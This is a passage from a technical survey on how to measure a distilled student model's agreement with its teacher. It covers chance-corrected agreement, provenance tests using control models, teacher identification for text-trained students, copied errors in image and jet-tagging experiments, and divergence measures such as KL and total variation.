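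Tieman and Markou avoid the assumption by measuring the chance rate. For each pair of models, they take the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions and calculate how often two of those would match. Once corrected for chance, CWA and CAPA rank pairs of models in almost the same order, but CAPA's values are higher because its chance rate is too low. However, if many of the other models also learned from the same teacher, the teacher's most common mistakes become part of the measured chance rate, and the correction removes some of the inheritance that the evaluator is looking for.

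A more serious problem is that all of the expected terms treat every input as equally hard. Suppose that 80% of a test is so easy that both models always get it right, and that each model independently has a 50% chance of being right on each remaining input. Both models are then 90% accurate, and they are both right or both wrong on 90% of inputs. Error consistency is therefore 0.44, and discrete CAPA with ten classes is 0.24. Both scores are higher than in the worked case, although neither model has influenced the other.

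This seems to happen in practice. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image-recognition networks with people on altered pictures such as silhouettes and line drawings. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other, whatever the networks' architecture. None of the networks was another's student, but all had been trained on the same image collection, ImageNet, and the same pictures were evidently hard for all of them. CWA only partly solves this problem. Its chance rate for matching wrong answers comes from the questions, but its chance rate for failing together still assumes that a model is equally likely to get every question wrong.

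Unequal accuracy also limits error consistency. The 95% teacher and 80% student from earlier can both be right or both be wrong on at most 85% of inputs, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.35. A student that copied everything it could might therefore look barely related to its teacher. Error consistency is zero if only one model makes mistakes, and undefined if neither does, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

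Scores also become unstable well before accuracy reaches 100%. Two 99%-accurate models make ten errors each on a test of 1,000 inputs, and each shared error raises error consistency by about 0.1. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test inputs with replacement and recalculating the score to see how much it varies. In their simulations, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and wider for models with very high or very low accuracy. When they applied the method to published comparisons between vision models and people, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

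### Using unrelated models as the baseline

An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring how much unrelated models agree. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) do this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* to check whether one language model is a modified version of another. In their example, a startup downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset), and claims to have built it from scratch. The tester can send prompts to the startup's model but can't see its weights.

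The test has five steps:

1. Choose control models that do similar work to the suspected parent but are not ancestors of the suspect.
2. Draw random short prompts whose continuation is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be a bad choice, since almost any model will continue it with "be".
3. Record each model's first output token for each prompt, and calculate the suspect's top-1 agreement with the parent and with every control.
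4. For each control, calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the suspect really agreed with the parent no more than with that control.
5. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ controls, the smallest must be at most $0.05/m$, the next at most $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Conclude that the suspect derives from the parent only if every p-value passes.

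The sliding thresholds come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm from sampling error below 5% across all the tests.

Suppose a suspect matches the parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest of ten controls on 38%. The p-value for that control is about 0.0007, which passes easily. If the suspect matched the parent on only 41%, the p-value would be about 0.085, which fails. With 41% and 38% on 3,000 prompts, it would be about 0.009, which passes.

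Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, a public repository. One had 10 pretrained models and 100 derived from them, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other had 57 pretrained and 383 derived models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. They used a harder version of the test that doesn't specify a parent in advance. It finds the pretrained model closest to the suspect and checks whether the suspect agrees with it significantly more than with all the others. Precision is the share of the test's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models it identifies.

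| Prompts per model | Precision (larger models) | Recall (larger models) | Precision (smaller models) | Recall (smaller models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

More prompts improve recall but slightly reduce precision, because the test detects unusual similarity, which does not always come from derivation. Two models trained on much the same data may really be slightly more alike than either is to the controls, and with enough prompts that small difference becomes significant. The 5% limit covers only chance variation in which prompts are drawn, so it does not protect against these false alarms. When the tester names a suspected parent in advance, precision is close to 100%, because a false alarm can then occur only if the test identifies that particular model.

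The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The collection of smaller models included some specialised for fields such as medicine or programming. Two programming models will agree with each other much more than with four general ones, whether or not the two are related. A control derived from the suspected parent causes the opposite error, because it raises the baseline and can hide a real connection.

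Better prompts can lower the chance rate directly. For each prompt, Nikolić and colleagues generated up to 64 candidates and kept the one on which the known models' answers varied most. This reduced agreement between the most similar pair of pretrained models from 64% to 16%, and 500 of these prompts did about as well as 3,000 ordinary ones. They tested none of this against a developer who deliberately alters a model's outputs to hide its origin.

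### Detecting a student that saw only text

A fine-tuned copy is relatively easy to recognise because it starts from its parent's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes them only a little, so the copy still behaves like its parent on random prompts unrelated to the new training data. A student that learned from a teacher's text starts from weights other than the teacher's. DeepSeek, for instance, made some of its small reasoning models by training existing Qwen models on text from DeepSeek-R1. A test of first tokens on random prompts would probably identify Qwen as the parent, which is correct for the weights, but it would not identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

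A student's text can also remain distinguishable from its teacher's after successful distillation. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether classifiers could tell a teacher's responses from its student's. Training on the teacher's responses made this harder in both the Qwen and Llama families, but the classifiers could still detect differences.

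The most informative study of text-trained students is *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, by Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026). They trained four small models on text from three teachers, using two sets of mathematics prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Comparing the wording of the student's answers with each candidate's identified the teacher for every student of a Llama teacher, but for only a third of Qwen3-8B's students and none of GPT-OSS-120B's. Comparing the probabilities that the student assigned to each candidate's text did no better overall, because some models write text that any student can predict easily.

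Their solution was to compare the student with an earlier version of itself. Let $\ell_S$ be the student's average penalty per token for a text, which is lower when the student finds the text more probable, and let $\ell_R$ be the same for the earlier version. Each candidate teacher $T$ answers $N$ prompts, and its score is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(x_i, y_i^T)-\ell_S(x_i, y_i^T)\right]$$

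where $y_i^T$ is the candidate's answer to prompt $x_i$. The score measures how much more probable the candidate's text became between the two versions. Text that was always easy to predict gains nothing from being easy, because both versions find it so.

The method identified the teacher of all 19 students. In a separate check, the right teacher already ranked first after a student had trained on 32 examples. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for each of seven publicly released models known to have learned from R1's text. It requires the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which an outsider may not have. It also depends on the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the success rate for the seven public models fell from 100% to zero. This seriously limits its use with proprietary teachers that hide their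 reasoning or show only a summary.

Picking the teacher from a list is also easier than establishing that the list contains it. To decide whether it did, Rawat and colleagues checked whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up exceeded a threshold, which they set using students whose teachers they knew. The threshold was correct in 63 of 76 cases when the student was new but its teacher had appeared among those examples, and in 46 of 76 when the teacher was new as well. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the full test never wrongly identified a remaining candidate as the teacher if the true teacher had appeared among the examples, but it did so for 5 of the 19 students if the true teacher was new. Someone trying to prove that a rival copied a particular model will probably also lack confirmed students of that model with which to set the threshold.

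*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) instead uses models that send each token to a few specialised parts called experts. If neither the suspect's nor the teacher's internals are accessible, the method trains a stand-in model on text from each and compares how the two stand-ins route tokens to experts. It separated distilled from undistilled students perfectly on every set of tasks, but that test used only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and students from one small model family.

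A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking the teacher's text. A watermark slightly favours certain tokens, following a secret pattern, and a student that trains on the text can pick up the same preference. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a detector tested on 1,200 students of a single watermarked teacher, with the threshold set to flag only one unrelated model in a thousand. It caught 79% of the students when the pattern depended on a one-token context and 45% when it depended on three tokens, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier detector. Because the owner chose the pattern at random, an unrelated model would match it only by chance, so the chance rate is known in advance and doesn't have to be estimated from controls. Further training on clean data weakens the signal in the student's text, but someone who can inspect the weights can still find it easily.

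## What agreement shows when distilled students are compared with controls

Researchers who run the distillation themselves can train controls that differ from the student only in the teacher's signal, while an outsider who suspects copying is limited to existing models. Several groups have trained such controls and found that they agree with the teacher surprisingly often.

### How closely students match

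Stanton and colleagues started this line of work in 2021. Their digit-recognition student agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time. They also tested a harder task, CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers. Because they shared an architecture (this is called self-distillation), the student could in principle copy its teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights. It was trained only on the teacher's probabilities, without true labels that might have made it differ from the teacher. Agreement on test images still stayed below 80%, even after 50,000 synthetic images were added to the distillation data.

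A teacher that averages the probabilities of several networks, called an ensemble, was easier to match. With five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher and one as the student, agreement reached 84.5% at a temperature of 4. It rose to 86%, the best result in that experiment, when the training images also included blends of two photographs. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths the teacher's scores for unlikely classes, which makes them easier to imitate.

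Results were similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model has to classify as positive or negative:

| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

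The IMDB scores overstate how closely the student matches its teacher, because when there are only two classes, two models that are both wrong on an example always give the same answer. With one network as the teacher, chance-corrected agreement is 0.58 on IMDB and 0.67 on ImageNet.

A lack of capacity does not explain the shortfall, since doubling the student's depth on CIFAR-100 raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The shortfall also occurs outside ResNets. Students with VGG, another common architecture, never exceeded 85% agreement.

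### Another teacher's student as the control

Stanton and colleagues used their second student, distilled from an independent teacher, to find out how much of this agreement came from the original teacher. This control had never seen the original teacher's outputs, yet it often agreed with that teacher nearly as well as the teacher's own student did. Most of the agreement on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence of which teacher a student had. In a hypothetical case where the original student scored 80% and the control 77%, only the 3-point difference would be evidence that this particular teacher had influenced its student.

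This is a demanding control. Any competent teacher will give a fox-like cat some probability of being a fox, so both students learn that resemblance and it doesn't add to the difference between them. A student may have learned a great deal from distillation and still show only a small difference, if another teacher would have taught it much the same things.

### Why the match stays incomplete

A student might fail to match its teacher because the distillation images don't reveal enough of the teacher's behaviour. Stanton and colleagues tested this by varying the images. Rotating them, flipping them or changing their colours raised agreement slightly in many cases, while adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers lowered it. Distilling on images that the teacher had not trained on brought agreement to about 85% at most. Raising the temperature, which adds no images, helped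 more than most of these changes, so they concluded that a shortage of teacher labels was probably not the main obstacle.

With only the usual crops and flips, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the distillation images themselves. Agreement on the distillation data fell to 95% when 50,000 synthetic images were added, and in self-distillation it was only 60% when rotation, vertical flips and colour changes were combined. Yet that combination gave better agreement on test images than some milder treatments that the student had matched more closely in training. A student can learn more about its teacher from varied images, but they are also harder to fit.

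To study the fitting problem alone, a smaller network, ResNet-20, was distilled into a copy of itself. After 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs, at least ten times as many as usual, it agreed on 83.3%. Switching from ordinary gradient descent to Adam, another popular training algorithm, lowered agreement.

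What did work was starting the student closer to the answer. They set its initial weights $\theta_S$ to a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_T$ and random ones $\theta_R$:

$$\theta_S = \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the trained student disagreed with its teacher on many images. At 0.375, which started the student closer to the teacher, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Training can evidently reach the teacher's solution when the student starts near it, but from an ordinary random start it reaches a different one.

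More data does not seem to remove this obstacle. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic extension of CIFAR-10 to give students up to 20 times as many images as their teacher had trained on. As the data grew, agreement on training images and agreement on new images converged, but below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. The researchers warn that they had not tuned the training settings for this experiment, which may have reduced the level they converged to.

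An agreement of 80% is therefore weak evidence that a student did not learn from its teacher, since even a student trained only on the teacher's outputs may score no higher. The jump in agreement near the teacher's weights also helps explain why fine-tuned copies, which start at $\lambda = 1$, are much easier to recognise than distilled students.

### Two controls without a real teacher

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a much larger set of comparisons, training 4,189 models on images, sound and text. For most tasks they trained three teachers from different random seeds. From each teacher they distilled ten students with $\alpha$, the weight on the teacher's signal, set to 0.1, ten with it set to 0.5 and ten with it set to 0.9. The main experiments used self-distillation at a temperature of 1.

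Their two controls separate different sources of agreement:

- The reordered control (same starting weights, true labels, different data order) shows how much agreement comes from the task, the architecture and the shared start.
- The uniform-target control (the one with the dummy teacher) shows how much agreement comes from softening the labels, with no information from a real teacher. Training on such a target is equivalent to label smoothing, a standard way of making models less overconfident.

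The study used top-1 disagreement and three measures that use more of each model's output. For each measure, it paired the ten students with ten control runs and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size and checks whether the ranks favour the students more than chance would explain. It then adjusted the results for the number of measures with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant findings. A result counted as transfer only if most of the measures improved significantly against both controls.

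A result can be positive even when the differences between students and controls are small, because the p-value before adjustment is about 0.001 whenever all ten differences favour the students. Mason-Williams and colleagues call a positive result "marginal" when the students barely differ from the controls.

The table shows how often each kind of model disagreed with the first teacher for each task, using the best value of $\alpha$ for the distilled and uniform-target models:

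| Task | Reordered control | Uniform-target control | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet, plain teacher | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, augmented teacher | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words) | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| UrbanSound8K (city noises) | 19.2% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| TinyShakespeare (next character) | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
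| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |

On SVHN, students distilled from the teacher and controls trained on a uniform target each disagree with the teacher on 4.2% of the images. The teacher is 95.2% accurate and the controls are 95.7% accurate, so the teacher and controls had to agree on at least 90.9% of the images. The distilled students' probabilities are much closer to the teacher's, with an average distance of 0.059 compared with 0.144 for the controls, but top-1 agreement doesn't measure this difference.

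Of the other two SVHN teachers, one produced clear transfer at the higher values of $\alpha$, including in top-1 answers, and the other produced almost none. An experiment with a single teacher could therefore have found either result.

The SpeechCommands results show why one control may not be enough. Distillation reduced disagreement by 3.0 percentage points compared with the reordered control. But the uniform target alone reduced it by 1.9 points, probably in part because it made the model more accurate (89.2% against 87.0%). Only the remaining 1.1 points depend on information from the teacher.

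The two TinyImageNet rows differ only in how the researchers trained the models. The plain teacher got 99.98% of its training images right with very high confidence. At a temperature of 1, its probabilities on those images were nearly identical to the true labels, so the student and the control were trained on almost the same targets. For the augmented row, the researchers randomly distorted the training images. This teacher got only 84% of its training images right, though it did better on test images (63.9% against 60.5%), and its probabilities differed much more from the labels.

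Raw agreement between student and teacher was about the same in both versions, at 84.9% and 86.4%, so without controls the two students would look equally faithful. But agreement exceeded that of the better control by 0.2 points with the plain teacher and by 5.9 points with the augmented one.

Unlike the control of Stanton and colleagues, neither of these controls learned from another real teacher. The 5.9 points are good evidence that students took something from their teacher's probabilities. But some of what they took may be general knowledge about which classes resemble each other, which a different augmented teacher would also have given them.

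### Copied errors and copied right answers

Mason-Williams and colleagues also split agreement according to whether the teacher was right. Let $A_{\text{correct}}$ be the share of matching answers among inputs the teacher gets right, and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ the share among inputs it gets wrong. For a student $S$, a control $B$ and a teacher $T$, the gains are

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(S,T) - A_{\text{correct}}(B,T)$$

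$$\Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(S,T) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(B,T)$$

Negative asymmetric transfer is transfer in which $\Delta_{\text{incorrect}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{correct}}$. This was the usual pattern wherever transfer was more than marginal. With the augmented TinyImageNet teachers, agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about 12 percentage points at $\alpha = 0.9$, far more than agreement on its correct answers. For the Shakespeare model, the largest gains were 10 points on errors and just over 2 on correct answers.

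The gap was wider for larger students. As the width of a Shakespeare student increased from 10% to 100% of its teacher's, the gain on right answers grew about 2.4 times and the gain on errors grew more than five times.

Part of the explanation is in the loss. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for a wrong answer $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{S,k}} = p_{S,k} - \alpha\,p_{T,k}$$

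Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. Without a teacher, only $p_{S,k}$ remains, so training always pushes a wrong answer down. With a teacher, it pushes the answer down only until its probability reaches $\alpha\,p_{T,k}$. Suppose that a teacher looks at a training picture of a cat and gives 0.60 to fox, 0.30 to cat and 0.10 to dog. A student that fits this picture perfectly will end up with:

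| Weight on the teacher | Fox | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The student repeats the teacher's error as its top-ranked answer only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.77. At lower values, the error changes the student's probabilities but not its top-ranked answer. A uniform target gives every wrong answer the same probability, so it does not favour the teacher's.

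Mason-Williams and colleagues present this as a mechanism consistent with their results and do not claim that such transfer is unavoidable. The calculation applies to training inputs, while they measured the asymmetry on test inputs. Still, the calculation suggests a fairly benign explanation for the asymmetry. Where the teacher is right and confident, its signal repeats the label, which the reordered control also learns from. The teacher's signal differs mainly where it departs from the labels, so the student should differ from the control mainly there, even if it copies everything equally well.

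Agreement also has more room to rise on the teacher's errors than on its right answers. The reordered control for the augmented TinyImageNet teacher was 64.0% accurate and agreed with the teacher on 80.4% of test images. Together with the teacher's accuracy, these figures imply that the control matched at least 85% of the teacher's right answers and at most 73% of its errors.

The overall reduction in disagreement, 6.0 points, allows a rough estimate of the gain on the teacher's right answers. The teacher is wrong on 36% of the images, so if the 12-point gain on errors is relative to this control, it accounts for about 4.3 of the 6.0 points. The remaining 1.7 points come from the 64% of images the teacher gets right, which implies a gain of about 2.6 points on those images. If the control matched 91.5% of the right answers and 61% of the errors, which would fit the overall figure, distillation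 closed about 31% of the gap to full agreement in both cases. With other starting rates, it would have closed a larger share of one gap than of the other. We therefore cannot conclude from the percentage-point gains alone that students copy errors more readily than right answers.

Copying a teacher's error does not always make the student less accurate. Under the same assumption, the student matches the teacher on about 60 more of every 1,000 test images than the control does, and the teacher is wrong on about 43 of these. The distilled students' accuracy was still slightly higher than the control's, at 64.2%, so they must have gained about 17 right answers where the teacher was right and lost about 15 where it was wrong. On the other 28 or so images, the control was also wrong, and the students replaced its wrong answer with the teacher's.

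For a small Shakespeare student, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 reduced the largest gain on errors from 6.3 points to 2.2, and the largest gain on right answers from 1.9 to 0.1. By contrast, Stanton and colleagues had found in their earlier CIFAR-100 work that a higher temperature increased agreement. Their ResNet-56 teachers were almost certain about every training image, so a high temperature exposed differences that the student would otherwise have missed. The Shakespeare teacher predicted only 72% of its training characters correctly, so its probabilities were already spread out. The main formula in the newer paper also leaves out the factor $\tau^2$ that normally keeps the teacher's influence steady as the temperature rises, although a later passage mentions it. If the training code left it out too, a higher temperature would have weakened the teacher's signal.

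### Where a closer match goes with better answers

In these experiments, where the teacher and student always trained on the same data, close imitation looked unattractive, and on several tasks the uniform-target control was the most accurate model of all. Lanzillotta and colleagues instead trained a teacher on a full dataset, then trained pairs of students on a fraction of it, with one student in each pair learning from the teacher's probabilities and the other from the labels.

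When trained on 10% of CIFAR-100, the label-trained student was 35.4% accurate and the distilled student about 61%. Label smoothing added only 0.4 percentage points to the label-trained score, so soft targets alone do not account for the improvement. With the full dataset, distillation added 2.1 points and label smoothing 0.5. An experiment that uses only the full dataset would therefore miss most of the accuracy gain that distillation can produce.

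They also compared each distilled student's gain in accuracy over the label-trained student with its gain in top-1 agreement. The two gains were strongly correlated across dataset sizes, which they took as a sign that matching the teacher may drive the improvement when data is scarce.

Some of that correlation would appear even if the student copied none of the teacher's particular choices. A model trained on labels with the full dataset was 74.4% accurate, and the teacher was trained the same way from a different random start. If the teacher was equally accurate, the student with 35.4% accuracy could agree with it on at most 61% of images. If their errors were independent, raising the student's accuracy from 35.4% to 61% would raise expected agreement from about 26% to about 45%. Splitting the gain in agreement by whether the teacher was right, as Mason-Williams and colleagues do, would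 show how much the distilled student had also moved towards its teacher's mistakes.

A particle physics study provides that split. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A jet tagger is a model that picks out the jets that came from a top quark. All other jets are background, and a useful tagger must let very few of them through. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into five kinds of small student and also trained each kind without a teacher.

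They set each model's threshold so that it accepted half of the top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it accepted by mistake. The test set has about 200,000 background jets. The table gives the counts for their strongest teacher and a small transformer student, averaged over three runs:

| Background jets | Accepted by the student trained alone | Accepted by the distilled student |
|---|---|---|
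| Teacher correctly rejects | 303 | 100 |
| Teacher wrongly accepts | 211 | 235 |
| Total mistakes | 514 | 335 |

Distillation removed 203 mistakes and added 24. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes but avoided a larger number of other mistakes. The benefit was smaller with a weak teacher. Distilling the same student from the weakest of the six teachers removed 98 mistakes and added 43.

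Agarwal and colleagues also looked at background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its own teacher had accepted it. This comparison is similar to the independent-teacher control in the CIFAR-100 experiments, and it ties the mistakes to a particular teacher rather than to jets that are hard for any model to classify.

Distillation did not help on every kind of jet. Of the 10% of top-quark jets on which the strongest teacher was least confident, it misclassified about half as background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on these jets, and distillation made students more likely to repeat its mistakes.

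### What explains the difference

Much of the apparent conflict between the jet study and Mason-Williams and colleagues comes from counting differently. The strongest teacher in the jet study wrongly accepts about 310 background jets. The student trained alone repeats 211 of these mistakes (68%) and the distilled student repeats 235 (76%), so agreement on the teacher's errors rises by nearly 8 percentage points. On the roughly 199,690 background jets that the teacher gets right, agreement rises by only 0.1 points, from 99.85% to 99.95%. By the definition above, this is an extreme case of negative asymmetric transfer. The distilled student still makes 179 fewer mistakes than the student trained alone, because the smaller gain applies to over 600 times as many jets.

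The remaining difference depends largely on how much better the teacher is than the control. As a student matches its teacher more closely, its accuracy has to approach the teacher's. In self-distillation on a shared dataset, the teacher and control are about equally accurate, so the student has little accuracy to gain by matching the teacher. For example, the augmented TinyImageNet teacher was 63.9% accurate and its reordered control was 64.0% accurate. By contrast, the jet teacher let through about 40% fewer background jets than the student trained alone, and the teachers in the small-data experiments were trained on up to 50 times as many CIFAR images as their students.

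The synthetic-image experiments by Stanton and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding images increased agreement whether the teacher was a single ResNet-56 or an ensemble of three. The single network's student was initially more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose. The ensemble was more accurate than its student, and the student's accuracy rose slightly.

However, a student may gain little from a more accurate teacher if the teacher's outputs add little to the labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues distilled their plain TinyImageNet teacher, which had 60.5% accuracy, into a smaller network that reached 50.3% on its own. The distilled student stayed at about 50% and disagreed with its teacher as often as the reordered control did. The teacher had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so its outputs at a temperature of 1 added little to the labels. On ImageNet,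 by contrast, a teacher with 80.9% accuracy raised a smaller student from 68.0% to 70.3%, while training with the best uniform target raised it to 68.4%.

Accuracy gains can also vary while agreement stays about the same. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares four pairs of ResNet teachers and students on CIFAR-10. Agreement was similar in every pair, but the accuracy gains depended on the student's size. This evidence is weak, since none of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

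Distillation clearly reduced the jet student's total number of mistakes, which is what matters most to someone choosing a jet tagger. Someone worried about a known fault in the teacher needs to know how often the student repeats the teacher's errors. On the background jets, overall disagreement between the student and its teacher fell from about 0.20% to 0.09% with distillation, but this figure gives almost no indication that the distilled student repeats three-quarters of the teacher's false alarms. That fraction doesn't measure the teacher's influence either, because the student trained without the teacher already repeated 68% of them.

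## Measures that compare whole probability distributions

The probabilities that Goel and colleagues used to illustrate CAPA are also useful for comparing other measures. Suppose a teacher is at (0.51, 0.49), one student is at (0.49, 0.51) and another is at (0.99, 0.01). The second student shares the teacher's top answer but treats a near coin-flip as a near certainty. Top-1 agreement favours the overconfident student, while measures that use all the probabilities favour the other one:

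| Measure | Student at (0.49, 0.51) | Student at (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| KL divergence, teacher to student | 0.0008 | 1.57 |
| KL divergence, student to teacher | 0.0008 | 0.62 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| L2 distance | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The KL and Jensen–Shannon figures are in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms.

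### What each measure rewards

Write $p_k$ for the teacher's probability of answer $k$ on one input and $q_k$ for the student's. Evaluators calculate each measure on every input and average the results. Total variation is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| = 1 - \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one model's distribution into the other's. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the same in both directions. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one group of answers.

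KL divergence depends on the direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The version on the left, forward KL, penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL penalises a student for favouring answers that the teacher considers unlikely. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this encourages the student to settle on one of the teacher's likely answers and neglect the others. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01:

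| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability too widely, and reverse KL is lower for the one that concentrates it too much, even though both students match the teacher's top answer.

KL has no upper limit, and forward KL is infinite if the student rules out an answer that the teacher considers possible. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

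$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* uses it for a score called probability loyalty, which is $1-\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}}$.

A small KL guarantees a small total variation, because $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality). *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by sorting all the answers into two groups, which cannot raise the KL, and then showing that for two groups the KL is at least twice the squared difference in probability. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL. If a teacher gives an answer a probability of 1% and the student gives it one in a trillion, the total variation can be only 0.01 while the KL is about 0.22, and the KL grows without limit as the student's probability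 approaches zero.

L2 distance, which Mason-Williams and colleagues call activation distance, is $\sqrt{\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2}$. Squaring makes a few large differences count for more than many small ones. If a student moves 0.2 of probability from one token to another, the L2 distance is 0.28. If it moves the same total evenly from a thousand tokens to a thousand others, the L2 distance is 0.009. Total variation is 0.2 in both cases.

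Rank disagreement, another of their measures, ignores the size of the probabilities. It compares the two models' full rankings position by position and counts the positions that differ. The count can be high even when the rankings are similar. If a student moves the teacher's last choice from 100th place to first, all 100 positions change, although the other 99 answers are still in the same order. Swapping the two least likely answers also counts as much as swapping the top two. Lan and colleagues use less strict measures, including the overlap between the two models' $k$ most likely tokens and the rank that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. The second measure distinguishes a student that ranks the teacher's choice second from one that ranks it 500th.

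### Working with only some of the probabilities

All the divergences need probabilities from both models, and rank disagreement needs full rankings, so none of these measures works directly with a teacher that returns only text. If a service gives probabilities for only the most likely tokens, the evaluator has to decide how to treat the remaining tokens.

One option is to merge the rest into a single "other" answer. Merging answers never raises total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence, as *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) notes in a study of compressed language models, and it never raises KL either. The result can therefore understate a divergence but not overstate it. The error is often small. When Felicio used the 64 most likely tokens plus a remainder, full-vocabulary values were typically 0.1% higher for total variation and 0.3% higher for KL.

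Another, much riskier option is to discard the rest and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes the extreme case, where the evaluator keeps a single token. After rescaling, that token has a probability of 1 under both models, so the divergence is zero whatever they predicted.

### What a disagreement requires

In the opening example, the student was very close to its teacher and could disagree with it only because the teacher was almost undecided. Felicio proves more generally that if the two models rank different answers first, their total variation must be at least half the teacher's margin.

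Let the teacher rank answer $i$ first and the student rank answer $j$ first. The teacher's margin $\delta$ is its lead over its second choice, so $\delta \le p_i - p_j$. The student prefers $j$, so $q_j - q_i$ is zero or more, and adding it gives

$$\delta \;\le\; p_i - p_j \;\le\; (p_i - q_i) + (q_j - p_j)$$

The first bracket is how much probability $i$ loses between teacher and student. It can't exceed the total lost by all answers, which is the total variation. The second bracket is how much $j$ gains, and the same limit applies. So $\delta \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$.

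The teacher that gave a picture 0.72 for cat and 0.20 for fox has a margin of 0.52. Any student whose total variation from that teacher is below half the margin, 0.26, must also rank cat first.

Combining this with Pinsker's inequality shows that the models must agree whenever the margin exceeds $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For the cat picture, this covers any forward KL below about 0.135. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, works out the exact threshold. The smallest KL that can displace the teacher's first choice comes from a student that gives the top two answers their average probability and leaves the others alone:

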